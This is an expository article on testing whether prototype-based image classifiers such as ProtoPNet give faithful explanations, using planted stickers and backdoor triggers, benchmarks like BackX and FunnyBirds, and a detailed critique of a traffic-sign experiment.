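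In *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023), each number in a feature vector stands for one prototype, so the network stores no separate prototype vectors. At every position, it rescales these numbers to add up to 1. Ideally, one number is then close to 1 and the others close to 0, so that each position belongs to a single prototype. The network again takes each number's maximum over all positions and computes a weighted sum of these maxima, but most weights are zero and none is negative. If it finds no relevant prototype, all class scores stay near zero and it can leave the image unclassified.

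PIP-Net doesn't need projection because it has no stored vector to replace. It illustrates a prototype with training patches that activate it strongly. Before it learns the classes, it learns to assign the same prototype to two altered copies of the same patch. The developers choose alterations that leave the copies looking alike to a person. PIP-Net also has a finer grid, of 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 positions, so each position corresponds to a square 8 or 9 pixels wide instead of 32. On the bird photographs, the more accurate version reached 84.3% accuracy and explained the predicted class with four prototypes on average.

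Ma and colleagues' ProtoViT uses a vision transformer as its backbone. The transformer produces a feature vector for each image patch and another that summarises the whole image. ProtoViT subtracts this summary from each patch's vector before comparing it with the prototypes. Each prototype consists of up to four smaller vectors, or parts, which the network matches one at a time to different patches. It matches the closest pair first, then looks for each further match only near the previous one. The similarity score is the sum of the similarities between matched vectors, measured by the angle between them, with a correction for prototypes that have fewer than four parts. The matched patches need not form a rectangle, so a prototype can follow a wing or a tail as it changes shape. An extra training stage removes parts that do not resemble the rest of their prototype.

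ProtoViT needs no enlargement, because each feature vector belongs to a known patch and the explanation draws a box around that patch. The box always marks the patch whose vector the network matched, but the vector also contains information from the rest of the image. The subtraction alone would introduce this information, and the transformer's layers also mix patches. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their network is not immune to this problem and note that deep convolutional networks share it.

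### The links in an explanation

A user can read ProtoPNet's explanation as "the network predicted 'stop' because this lettering looks like that lettering". This reading connects the class to the image through four links.

| Link | What the network computes | What the user concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Scores to class | A weighted sum of similarity scores | These matches decided the class |
| Features to prototype | The distance between two vectors | The two patches have something in common |
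| Grid position to pixels | No such step; the heatmap is an enlarged map | The evidence came from the highlighted pixels |
| Prototype to human meaning | No such step; the user interprets a picture | The prototype stands for lettering |

The similarity scores and the weights fully determine the predicted class. Anyone can recompute the prediction from them with a calculator, and changing one score changes the result by exactly the amount the weights imply.

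The distance between features and prototype is also calculated exactly. The network uses this distance, and after projection the stored vector comes from a training photograph. But a small distance shows only that the backbone produced nearly the same numbers for two positions. The explanation does not show why the numbers are similar, and the cause might be colour, shape or a sticker beside the letters. Nauta and colleagues found with ProtoTree that it was not always clear why the model scored an image as highly similar to a prototype.

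The link from grid position to pixels can fail because the enlargement misplaces the highlight or because the feature vector draws on pixels outside the region it nominally describes. The link to human meaning depends on the user as well as the network. *PIP-Net* was designed to make this link more reliable, but *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that PIP-Net users often see prototypes without a clear concept.

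An error in one of the later links leaves the earlier ones intact. Suppose the backbone's features around the lettering also respond to the yellow sticker. The prototype's picture shows the letters, so the user reads it as "lettering". If removing the sticker lowers the similarity score from 4.6 to 0.7, the class score falls by 3.9 even though the lettering has not changed. The sum is correct both with and without the sticker, but the user does not learn in either case that the sticker made the difference.

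### What "correct by design" covers

In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) consider the reasoning of such networks correct by design, because the explanation is part of the model that makes the prediction rather than a separate account that could be wrong. But they note that the step that turns prototypes into pictures is not guaranteed to be faithful.

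Their claim holds for the computation from the feature grid to the class, but not for the whole path from the image, because the explanation leaves out the backbone. Nauta and Seifert acknowledge this omission and call it intentional, but they discuss it under completeness, which they treat as separate from correctness. The omission is large because DenseNet-161, one of the backbones that Chen and colleagues used, has about 28.7 million weights, while the prototypes and last layer of a ProtoPNet for 200 bird species contain between 0.7 and 1.4 million numbers. In Azzolin and colleagues' graph networks, the false explanations likewise arose before the part of the computation that was correct by design.

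The exception for pictures is also broader than it sounds. Without the pictures, a user would learn only that some numbered prototype had matched at row 2, column 3 with a score of 4.6. Everything that could reveal a sticker depends on the pictures and the features behind them. So even on Nauta and Seifert's own terms, the link from grid position to pixels needs testing. The features need testing too, because even a perfectly drawn box would not show what they respond to. Nauta and Seifert assess the match with human concepts under other headings.

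For the pictures, they recommend removal tests adapted to prototype networks. A prototype for car tyres will still match another tyre if the experimenter hides one of four, so the test has to hide every patch that is sufficiently similar to the prototype. In the stop-sign example, if the octagon's best-matching corner has a squared distance of 0.1 and another corner has 0.12, hiding the first lowers the similarity score only from 2.4 to 2.2. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the hidden corner hardly mattered.

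They also recommend synthetic images in which the experimenter knows in advance which features determine the class. If the network has learned to use those features, its prototypes should show them. Nauta and Seifert suggest that near-perfect accuracy makes it safe to assume the network has learned them, but this holds only if no other feature in the images predicts the class equally well, as a sticker on every stop sign would.

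## How a planted artifact tests an explanation

When two features predict the class equally well, accuracy on ordinary images cannot show which one a network learned. An experimenter can find out by adding one of the features, such as a sticker, to the training images. The experimenter then knows exactly which pixels the sticker covers and can show the network the same photograph with and without it.

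### The procedure

1. Plant the artifact in a chosen share of the training images. Keep the labels for a Clever Hans artifact, or change them to a target class for a backdoor trigger.
2. Train the network in the usual way.
3. Measure accuracy on the artifact test set and the clean test set. A clear difference shows that the network depends on the artifact.
4. Compute explanations for images with the artifact, and check whether they show it.

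The third step is necessary because planting an artifact doesn't guarantee that the network learns it. If every stop sign in the training data has a sticker, the network can learn the sticker, the octagon or both. If only half have one, it has to learn something else to recognise the rest, and it will probably depend less on the sticker. A backdoor trigger leaves fewer alternatives, because a stop sign with the trigger and the label "speed limit" differs from an ordinary stop sign only in the trigger. The network must either learn the trigger or memorise the individual photographs.

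A network can learn to respond to a planted trigger from very few altered images. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) planted a trigger in 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and the trained network then assigned 97.5% of test images with the trigger to the target class. On German traffic signs, the figure was 74.5% when 0.1% of the training images had the trigger and 99.7% when 0.5% did. Networks that had never trained on the trigger assigned less than 1% of the same test images to the target class. Training with the trigger lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.5 percentage points.

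The third and fourth steps together have four possible outcomes.

| Network depends on the artifact | Explanation shows the artifact | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The explanation is right about the artifact, unless it would mark any conspicuous patch |
| Yes | No | The explanation is unfaithful, because it omits something the network used |
| No | Yes | The explanation is unfaithful, because it credits something the network did not use |
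| No | No | The explanation is right to omit the artifact, but it might also omit one that mattered |

Without comparing accuracy, an experimenter cannot tell the second outcome from the fourth. For Lapuschkin and colleagues' horse pictures, a heatmap that left out the copyright watermark would have been right for their deep network but wrong for their older classifier, which relied on the watermark.

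The first outcome needs a control, because a heatmap that only traces edges would also highlight a square yellow sticker. The experimenter can rule this out by giving the same images to a second network trained without the sticker. A faithful explanation highlights the sticker for the first network but not for the second.

### Scoring the explanation

The most common score for heatmaps is the overlap between the highlighted area and the artifact's mask, the set of pixels the artifact covers. Intersection over union measures this overlap by dividing the number of pixels in both areas by the number in at least one. If a trigger measures 20 by 20 pixels, a heatmap that highlights a 50 by 50 square around all of it scores 400 / 2,500 = 0.16. A heatmap that highlights only half of the trigger and nothing else scores higher, at 200 / 400 = 0.5. ProtoPNet's boxes are at least as large as the 50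 by 50 square, so they would score badly on small artifacts even if they were always in the right place.

Recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the heatmap highlights, so it is 1 for the large square and 0.5 for the half. A heatmap that highlighted the whole image would also have a recall of 1, so the experimenter has to fix the number of highlighted pixels in advance.

Another way to score an explanation is to remove the area it highlights and check whether the artifact still changes the prediction. When the artifact was planted, the experimenter can fill that area with pixels from the original photograph instead of leaving it blank, as ordinary deletion tests do. If the heatmap highlighted the artifact, the prediction should return to the true class.

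A self-explaining network also has components that the experimenter can delete, such as a prototype that seems to show the sticker. If the network relies on the sticker only through that prototype, deleting it should close the accuracy gap between the two test sets. Suppose a network recognises 98% of stop signs with the sticker and 60% without it. If deleting the prototype changes these figures to 62% and 60%, nearly all of the network's dependence on the sticker came through the prototype, even though the network is now less accurate. If the figures are 95% and 60%, the sticker still affects the prediction through another part of the network.

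### Backdoored ImageNet networks

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) used this idea to test seven post-hoc methods. They planted triggers in 36 ImageNet classifiers with three architectures. Half of the networks had one target class and a grey square trigger 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes, each with its own trigger that differed from the others in texture, colour or shape. For each network, they drew 100 test images and explained those that the trigger had caused the network to misclassify. This selection checks dependence on the trigger for each image separately, which is stricter than comparing averages.

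One example is a photograph of a harvester with a yellow square in the corner. The network labelled it "tench", a kind of fish, because of the square, but the heatmap highlighted the hay.

Lin and colleagues scored the heatmaps by overlap with the trigger and by recovering rate, the share of images that returned to their true class when the original pixels replaced the highlighted area. No method was best for every network, and average overlap ranged from 0.02 to 0.80. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for many altered copies of the image, had the best recovering rate in 14 of the 18 networks with eight triggers. The researchers conclude that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger. LIME's recovering rates support this conclusion better than its average overlap, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

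The results for Grad-CAM show why one score is not enough. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their influence on the class and enlarges the result to the size of the image, so its heatmaps are coarse, like ProtoPNet's. On one network with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, its overlap was 0.16 and every image recovered, because the highlighted area contained the whole trigger. On another network with a 40-pixel trigger, its overlap was 0.17 but only 13% of the images recovered, because it highlighted only a small region inside the trigger and the rest of the trigger still worked. The recovering rate is not enough by itself either, because a heatmap that highlights everything restores the whole photograph and would get a nearly perfect rate.

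Changing how overlap is scored can reverse the ranking of methods. *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the overlap test on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. Lin and colleagues had used a fixed threshold to select the highlighted pixels, then drawn a box around them. Ya and colleagues instead took as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the trigger contains and compared them directly with the mask. They also ignored the sign of the scores for every method, while the earlier test did so only for some. For a square trigger in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, LIME's overlap rose from 0.002 to 0.979. Its average rank among the seven methods went from joint last to first on both datasets. Most of the change came from replacing the threshold.

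### The BackX benchmark

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, BackX, starts from four criteria for a test of explanations:

- The test must leave the network unchanged. Removing pixels and retraining, as in ROAR, violates this criterion.
- The test images must resemble the training images, which is the usual problem with deletion.
- The experimenter must know the correct explanation.
- The score must change when the explanation gets better or worse.

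Yang and colleagues rate their own benchmark, BackX, 3.5 out of 4, the highest of the benchmarks they compared. This is weak evidence that BackX is better, because they also chose the criteria, but the criteria are a useful checklist. They acknowledge that BackX meets the second criterion only approximately, since an image with half its trigger replaced is still slightly unusual.

The benchmark takes the top k% of pixels from a heatmap, replaces them with the original photograph's pixels and runs the network again. It then measures how often the network still gives the target class, and how much of the trigger the selected pixels covered. A further measure, fractional logit change, compares the class scores before and after the repair:

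(recovered share of the true class's score)² + (removed share of the target class's score)²

Suppose the score for the true class, "stop", is 8 on the clean photograph and 2 with the trigger, while the score for the target class, "speed limit", is 1 on the clean photograph and 9 with the trigger. After the repair, the scores are 5 and 3. The true class's score has risen by 3 of the 6 points it lost, and the target class's score has fallen by 6 of the 8 points it gained. The result is 0.5² + 0.75², or about 0.81, compared with 2 for a perfect repair. Yang and colleagues count both classes because repairing the pixels a heatmap highlights could lower the target class's score without restoring the true class's score.

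They tested nine post-hoc methods on three datasets. Methods based on the gradient (how the output changes when each pixel changes slightly) tended to do best, while methods that average gradients along a path from a reference image were more consistent across datasets. Grad-CAM and a related method generally did worse. All nine were better at lowering the target class than at restoring the true one.

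The setup affected these results too. Gradient methods did better when the experimenters ignored the sign of the pixel scores, and many methods gave different results when used to explain the network's final probabilities instead of the class scores that go into them. BackX also leaves out LIME and occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records the change in output. Yang and colleagues consider such methods unreliable and computationally demanding. These two came first and second in Ya and colleagues' corrected test, so the top methods in BackX are only the best of those it tested.

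### Other patterns that set off the backdoor

Ya and colleagues found that a network often does not learn the trigger exactly as the experimenter drew it, although scoring by overlap assumes that it does. For each backdoored network, they searched for 1,000 patterns that would also produce the target class. Many were located far from the planted trigger and were more effective than it. The network may also have learned only a corner of the trigger, in which case a heatmap that highlights just that corner is faithful but overlaps little with the mask.

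When they repeated the test with some of the patterns they had found, LIME's overlap on CIFAR-10 fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.07 and 0.31. Its average rank on the traffic signs fell to third.

As a remedy, they train the network against such patterns. Each training round searches for the most effective pattern that overlaps little with the planted trigger. It then adjusts the network so that this pattern no longer produces the target class, while clean images keep their correct labels and images with the real trigger still produce the target class. On CIFAR-10, the share of effective patterns found by one search method that overlapped substantially with the planted trigger rose from 42% before this training to 100% after it. For two other search methods, which the training had not used, the share rose from 19% to 83% and from 10% to 100%.

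The special training lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 78.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.6% to 93.9% on the traffic signs. Ya and colleagues reply that nobody will deploy these networks, which exist only to test explanation methods. This is a fair reply when ranking post-hoc methods that work on any network. It doesn't hold for a self-explaining network, because the explanation is part of the network under test and the special training might change both.

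The special training also changed the ranking less than the corrected scoring had. LIME, occlusion and feature ablation (which alters groups of pixels together) ranked first, second and third on both datasets when the researchers tested ordinary backdoored networks with the planted trigger, and they kept these places after the special training.

The objection limits what we can infer from a partial overlap, but an explanation that omits the trigger altogether is still wrong. If two photographs differ only in the planted pixels and the network classifies them differently, some of those pixels must have caused the change, even if other patterns might have had the same effect. The experimenter can find out which ones by restoring the trigger piece by piece. This is worthwhile because Lin and colleagues found that, in some images, a few leftover trigger pixels were enough to keep the wrong prediction.

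### Artifact and object together

A network may use both the sticker and the octagon. An explanation that shows both is then correct, and one that gives the sticker only a small share may be correct too. Comparing the two test sets can indicate how large that share should be, especially if the experimenter compares class scores as well as accuracy. BackX handles the same problem by subtraction. A stop sign with a trigger still looks like a stop sign, so the network may give "stop" a few points despite the trigger, and its measure counts only the change from that level.

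Like other removal tests, subtraction fails when the network can recognize a stop sign from either the sticker or the sign alone. Accuracy is then the same on both test sets, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the network ignores the sticker. The experimenter can detect this by putting the sticker on a different object, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the watermark onto a Ferrari. If the network classifies a speed-limit sign with the sticker as a stop sign, it has learned the artifact.

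This problem mainly affects Clever Hans artifacts, because the artifact and the object support the same class. A backdoor trigger supports a different class from the object, so the prediction shows which one determined it. A backdoor is therefore the cleaner test, but a developer worried about accidental shortcuts has reason to use a Clever Hans artifact despite the extra difficulty.

### Planted and natural artifacts

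Yang and colleagues' results are some evidence against the concern that planted artifacts are easier to find than natural ones because experimenters tend to choose small, bright patches with sharp edges. They blended their trigger into the photographs at different strengths, from barely visible to opaque. Even at 10% visibility, the trigger made the network predict the target class for 99.3% of CIFAR-10 images. The explanation methods did not locate the more visible triggers any better, and the share of training images with the trigger also made little difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network can learn an obvious trigger without changing its weights much, which would leave less for a gradient-based method to find.

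The result also weakens a common argument for planted artifacts, that a method that misses an obvious patch will surely miss a subtle one. How obvious an artifact is to a person apparently does not reliably predict whether these methods can locate it.

The experiments also included triggers that are invisible and different for each image. These experiments had to exclude ImageNet, because replacing the pixels highlighted by even a random heatmap could easily undo the trigger. Any test that scores a heatmap by replacing pixels therefore needs a random heatmap for comparison.

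All these triggers have a known mask. Natural artifacts may not have one, for instance when a hospital's scanner slightly darkens every image, and nobody has told the user where to look. If an explanation fails to reveal a planted artifact that the network used, this shows that it can omit something the network relies on. Success shows only that the explanation can reveal this kind of artifact to someone who knows what it looks like, so artifacts that nobody planted require separate evidence.

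### Birds with removable parts

A planted artifact gives the experimenter control over one feature of an otherwise uncontrolled photograph. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) gives control over the whole image by using computer-generated birds. The birds come in 50 classes, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The experimenter can render any bird again without its beak and leave everything else unchanged.

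The training set includes birds with missing parts, and the label for such a bird covers every class it could still belong to. A bird without a beak is therefore an ordinary input for the network, which satisfies Madsen and colleagues' validity condition. The experimenters remove the beak and measure how far the class score drops, so they don't have to assume that the network uses it.

For the single-deletion score, they rank the parts by their importance in the explanation and compare that ranking with the ranking by actual drops. They rescale the rank correlation so that 0 means opposite orders, 0.5 no relation and 1 perfect agreement. The earlier stop-sign explanation, with a rank correlation of −0.5, would score 0.25. Other scores measure whether the prediction stays the same when only the highlighted parts remain, and whether it changes when those parts are missing.

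Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. BagNet had the best overall score. All the methods were better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. ProtoPNet's single-deletion score was 0.24, which is worse than chance.

That score was wrong. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the benchmark's code. They also objected to how the benchmark turned ProtoPNet's explanations into part scores, because it filled each prototype's box with a single value even though one box could cover almost the whole bird. They instead used the similarity maps from which the boxes are drawn, weighting each map by its prototype's contribution to the class.

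| What the score measures for ProtoPNet | Original code | Error fixed | Error fixed, with similarity maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of parts agrees with actual drops | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Prediction survives when only highlighted parts remain | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Prediction changes when highlighted parts are missing | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The second and third scores are lower with the more precise maps because the boxes had marked too many parts as important. Those parts covered nearly the whole bird, so keeping them preserved the prediction and removing them changed it. The boxes therefore scored high even though they did little to narrow down which parts mattered.

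The good result may not hold for every backbone. The corrected figures are for a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone. Opłatek and colleagues trained their own networks and tested them with their own version of the code. In those tests, ResNet-50 scored 0.73 for the ranking of parts, but two other backbones scored 0.48 and 0.49, about the same as chance.

Hesse and colleagues also examined 1,000 of the image patches that ProtoPNet matched with its prototypes. Only 510 touched the same part of the bird as the prototype did, so a user would often see a beak compared with something else. About 26% touched none of the five parts, and 18.5% contained four or five of them. These counts describe the individual pairs of patches that a user sees. The corrected scores add up all the prototypes of a class, so they can rank the parts fairly well even if many of the pairs make no sense to a person.

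*ProtoQuant* (2026) still uses FunnyBirds to compare prototype networks. FunnyBirds has two main limits. Hesse and colleagues rank parts by removing them one at a time, which ignores interactions between parts, and rendered birds do not fully represent natural images. All five parts are also proper features of their class, so the benchmark can show whether an explanation ranks legitimate evidence correctly, but testing whether it reveals a shortcut requires a feature that does not belong to the class.

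## The traffic-sign experiment

In a study first released in August 2021, Gautam and colleagues added a spurious artifact, a yellow square, to stop signs in ProtoPNet's training data. They then trained the network and tried to find and delete the prototypes that had learned the square. They chose ProtoPNet because its explanations are easy to follow and because developers can add its prototype layer to any convolutional backbone.

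The photographs come from LISA, a dataset of video frames from a moving car. The researchers merged its 47 types of sign into five classes: stop, speed limit, yield, warning and restriction (such as "no left turn"). The stop class had 1,392 training images and included "stop ahead" signs. The backbone was ResNet34, a standard convolutional network, and each class had ten prototypes of 128 numbers. Otherwise they kept Chen and colleagues' settings. They projected the prototypes after every ten passes through the training data, then trained the last layer for 20 passes.

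The square looked like a Post-it note stuck to the bottom of the sign. In three versions of the training data, it was a Clever Hans artifact and appeared on 100%, 50% or 20% of the stop signs. In the fourth, it was a backdoor trigger. The researchers added it to 15% of the stop signs and relabelled those signs as speed limits. They tested every network on stop signs with the square and on stop signs without it. The accuracies below are for stop signs only.

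### A square on every stop sign

The network trained with the square on every stop sign recognised 100% of test signs with the square and 6.5% of those without it. (The text of the 2021 version gives 6.3%, but its table and the later journal version give 6.5%.) Random guessing among five classes would get 20% right, so the network did worse than chance without the square.

Gautam and colleagues then looked at pictures of the ten stop-sign prototypes and their heatmaps. None clearly highlighted the square, but prototypes 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it. To check, they deleted the prototypes individually and in every pair, and measured accuracy on signs with the square. Accuracy fell only when they deleted prototype 6 or 8, and it fell furthest, to 21.6%, when they deleted both.

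At this point the heatmaps seemed to have identified the right prototypes. The researchers retrained the last layer and left the backbone and prototypes unchanged. Accuracy on signs with the square went back up to 88.8%.

| Stage | With the square | Without the square | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 100% | 6.5% | +93.5 |
| Prototypes 6 and 8 deleted | 21.6% | 38.2% | −16.6 |
| Last layer retrained | 88.8% | 38.2% | +50.6 |

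Gautam and colleagues conclude that the remaining prototypes also contain information about the square. They add that accuracy on clean signs did not improve, so retraining had not led the network to use meaningful features of stop signs.

The first conclusion is sound. The two test sets differ only in the square, so the square must cause the 50.6-point difference between them, and it must act through prototypes that the researchers had not deleted. But some of these may not be stop-sign prototypes. The 40 prototypes of the other classes also remained, and the last layer can connect any prototype to any class. For example, the square might make a stop sign less similar to the yield-sign prototypes, which would lower the score for "yield".

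The rise in clean accuracy from 6.5% to 38.2% is harder to explain. With ProtoPNet's starting weights of 1 and −0.5, deleting a stop-sign prototype with a similarity score of 2 lowers the "stop" score by 2 and raises every other class score by 1. Similarity scores are never negative, so with these weights the deletion could not turn a wrong answer on a stop sign into a right one. Training must therefore have changed the weights enough for prototype 6 or 8 to lower the "stop" score or raise another class's score. Gautam and colleagues do not report the weights or discuss the rise. The rise shows that the two prototypes also affected how the network classified signs without a square, in a way their pictures do not explain.

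### Weaker shortcuts and the backdoor

The network trained with the square on half of the stop signs recognised 94.6% of clean stop signs and 100% of those with the square. When 20% of the training stop signs had the square, the figures were 95.8% and 99.7%. Both networks still depended on the square, but much less than the one trained with it on every stop sign.

In the 50% network, the heatmaps suggested that prototypes 4 and 9 had learned the square. In the backdoored network, the pictures suggested that speed-limit prototype 4 had learned the square and that the other nine stood for ordinary speed-limit signs. The researchers deleted the suspected prototypes in both networks and retrained the last layer. They report no deletions for the 20% network.

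| Network | Test signs | As trained | Suspects deleted | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on 50% of stop signs | With the square | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Without the square | 94.6% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Backdoor | With the square | 1.0% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| | Without the square | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |

Gautam and colleagues take the unchanged 100% in the first row as further evidence that the heatmaps mislead. But accuracy would probably have stayed at around 95% even if the deletion had removed the square's whole influence, because the 50% network recognised 94.6% of stop signs with no square. The gap between the two test sets is more informative. It was 5.4 points before the deletion, 7.0 after it and 5.5 after retraining, so the deletion did not reduce the network's dependence on the square. These are small differences from a single training run, and class scores would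 have been a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

Clever Hans artifacts are also harder than backdoor triggers to detect in a network's hidden activations. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) reports this result from an experiment that put the same small grey patch on CIFAR-10 images, once as a Clever Hans artifact and once as a backdoor trigger.

In the backdoored network, the deletion raised accuracy on signs with the square from 1% to only 6.5%. A successful deletion could have raised it to about 96%, because the rest of the sign still supports "stop".

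### Wrong heatmaps or redundant prototypes?

Gautam and colleagues treat the 100% network's recovery after retraining as evidence that the heatmaps were inaccurate. But the heatmaps might have been roughly right about the original network, if the other prototypes became important only once the last layer had new weights.

The results before retraining give this reading some support. With the original weights, deleting prototypes 6 and 8 removed the square's entire advantage, and the network did worse on signs with the square than on signs without it, perhaps partly because the square covers some of the sign. The two prototypes for which the heatmaps had given suggestive evidence were therefore the ones that mattered most to the network's decisions.

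Retraining also creates a different network from the one the heatmaps explained, an objection that also applies to the ROAR benchmark. Gautam and colleagues do not say which images they used for retraining. If they used the original training images, every stop sign had a square, and retraining would again have favoured weights that used the square. The 88.8% would then show that the similarity scores still contained information about the square, but not that the original network had used this information.

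*Association Restoration Test* (2026) is a method for auditing networks after someone has tried to remove a shortcut. It separately measures how well a probe (a small classifier trained on the network's features) can predict the spurious attribute and how far the shortcut behaviour can return while the original last layer stays in place. Gautam and colleagues' retraining changed the last layer, so it is closer to the first measurement.

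However, the deletions in the 100% network do not show that the other prototypes were inactive, because accuracy changes only when a decision changes. Suppose that on one image prototypes 6 and 8 each add 5 points to the "stop" score, the other eight add 1 point each, and the strongest rival class has 10 points. "Stop" wins by 18 to 10. If any two of the other eight are deleted, "stop" still wins by 16 to 10, but deleting 6 and 8 leaves it behind by 8 to 10 and causes an error. An experimenter who counts errors would conclude that only two prototypes matter, although the others supply 8 of the 18 points. If retraining then raises the weights of those eight so that each adds 1.5 points, "stop" has 12 points and wins again.

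The recovery in the 100% network is therefore compatible with both readings. The backdoored network gives better evidence against the heatmaps, because the deletion failed before any retraining. After the only prototype that appeared to show the square was removed, the network still misclassified 93.5% of the stop signs with the square. The square must have acted through prototypes whose pictures did not show it. Some of its effect may have come from lowering the similarity to stop-sign prototypes, but the pictures did not show that either. The prototypes were redundant, and the explanation wrongly indicated that only one of them had learned the trigger.

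The 100% network's explanation also failed in a way unrelated to retraining. None of the ten pictures clearly showed the square, even though the network depended on it for 93.5 percentage points of its accuracy. The researchers judged this by eye. They did not score the overlap between the heatmaps and the square, or ask people who didn't know about the square what they saw.

### Why the square spreads

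ProtoPNet's training can spread an artifact over many prototypes. All ten prototypes of a class have the same weight in the first training stage, so if the square predicts the class, making any of them respond to it can reduce the classification error. Neither the cluster cost nor the separation cost confines the square to one prototype.

In the backdoored network, the cluster cost may have led the backbone to produce similar features for the square and for the digits on a speed-limit sign. This cost also pulls the relabelled stop signs towards a speed-limit prototype, and the backbone can lower it by making those features similar. The prototype's picture would then show digits, but the prototype would respond to both the digits and the square. Gautam and colleagues did not test this mechanism, but it fits the results of PRP, their method for tracing similarity scores back to the pixels,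 which indicated that the square activated almost all of the speed-limit prototypes.

Schlinge and colleagues found signs of a similar entanglement in networks without a planted artifact. ProtoPNet activated a relatively large number of prototypes for each image, and its classifications depended sensitively on how these prototypes interacted. Some of them were not distinctive of any one class. They also found that ProtoPNet's automatic pruning does not simply remove the background prototypes it is meant to remove.

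In their 2021 introduction, Gautam and colleagues attribute the failure of deletion to coarse and imprecise heatmaps. Sharper heatmaps would help a user discover the square, but they would not make deletion work. If all ten stop-sign prototypes respond to the square, a user with accurate heatmaps would have to delete all ten, which would leave the class with no prototypes of its own.

### Later experiments with planted squares

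Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the traffic-sign experiment on a newer self-explaining network such as ProtoTree, PIP-Net or ProtoViT. In the closest later studies, researchers planted coloured squares in bird photographs and trained versions of ProtoPNet on them, mainly to develop better repair methods.

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) placed a fixed-size square at a random position in the image. It introduced ProtoPDebug, which lets a user reject prototypes and then retrains the network with penalties meant to keep them from returning. In the paper's comparison, an earlier method that has the user mark the relevant area image by image did not seem able to fix the problem completely. In *But that's not why* (2022), Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues also used further training to remove spurious prototypes or make them respond to the object.

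Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. They took a dataset of 200 bird species and added a coloured square to every training image of the first 100 species, using a different colour for each. They then trained a ProtoPNet with a VGG-19 backbone and recruited 31 people online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a coloured square. The participants removed 80.8 prototypes on average, though the number varied widely between people.

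This result counts against a general claim that ProtoPNet's pictures hide planted artifacts. In one published example, a prototype's four strongest matches all centre on an orange square. Donnelly and colleagues used a different backbone, different images and a different similarity measure from Gautam and colleagues, so it is unclear why the squares were easier to see.

It is also unclear whether removing the prototypes made the network independent of the squares. Donnelly and colleagues keep the backbone and the prototypes fixed and compute a set of last layers that perform nearly as well as the best one on the training data. When a user rejects a prototype, the method selects a last layer that gives that prototype no weight. This lowered validation accuracy by only 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.4 when they simply set the rejected prototypes' weights to zero. But these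 results do not compare accuracy with and without the squares. The network could have kept its accuracy by relying more on the birds, or on other prototypes that still responded to the squares.

The traffic-sign results make the second possibility more serious, especially because Donnelly and colleagues select last layers by how well the layers perform on training images that contain the squares. In one of their examples, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

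Prototypes are not always so easy to replace. In a network for classifying skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues identified ten of 21 prototypes that either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. Their method indicated that the tenth, which also seemed to reflect a spurious feature, was essential to the network's performance. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

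### How far the results reach

Gautam and colleagues planted one artifact in one small dataset and tested one self-explaining architecture with one backbone. The backbone may matter, because Opłatek and colleagues found large differences between backbones in how well ProtoPNet's explanations ranked the parts of a bird.

The study also reports only one trained network for each version of the training data. Training starts partly from random numbers, so another run might have concentrated the square in fewer prototypes or spread it more widely. For the journal version (*Pattern Recognition*, 2023), Gautam and colleagues repeated five times one of their methods for separating images with the square from those without it, but they report the same single accuracy values for the networks. Chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain a gap of 93.5 points, but they could explain the small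 changes in the 50% network.

Retraining the last layer on stop signs without squares would have been a useful control. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that ordinary networks often learn the proper features of a class well enough even when they seem to rely heavily on spurious ones. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set of images in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the class, matched or outperformed the best existing methods on standard benchmarks.

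If the same treatment had raised the 100% network's accuracy on clean stop signs well above 38.2%, its prototypes would have contained usable information about the signs themselves. The treatment might work less well on ProtoPNet than on an ordinary ResNet34, because ProtoPNet's last layer receives only 50 similarity scores in this experiment, compared with 512 features for the ResNet34. Because Gautam and colleagues did not run this control, their claim that removing learned artifacts from ProtoPNet is "unfeasible" is too strong. They showed only that deleting the prototypes that look suspicious and then retraining the last layer fails.

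They concluded in 2021 that self-explaining models are "still very far from achieving the required quality of explanations". In the journal version, they limit this judgement to ProtoPNet, the only model their evidence covers, and leave tests with other datasets, artifacts and prototype networks to future work. Neither version defines the required quality or gives a threshold for it.

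## Tracing a prototype's score back to the pixels

Gautam and colleagues attributed the misleading traffic-sign explanations to ProtoPNet's method of drawing heatmaps, which enlarges a 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the image. Their replacement, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), traces a prototype's similarity score backwards through the backbone and assigns each pixel a share of it.

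### Why enlarging the map misplaces the evidence

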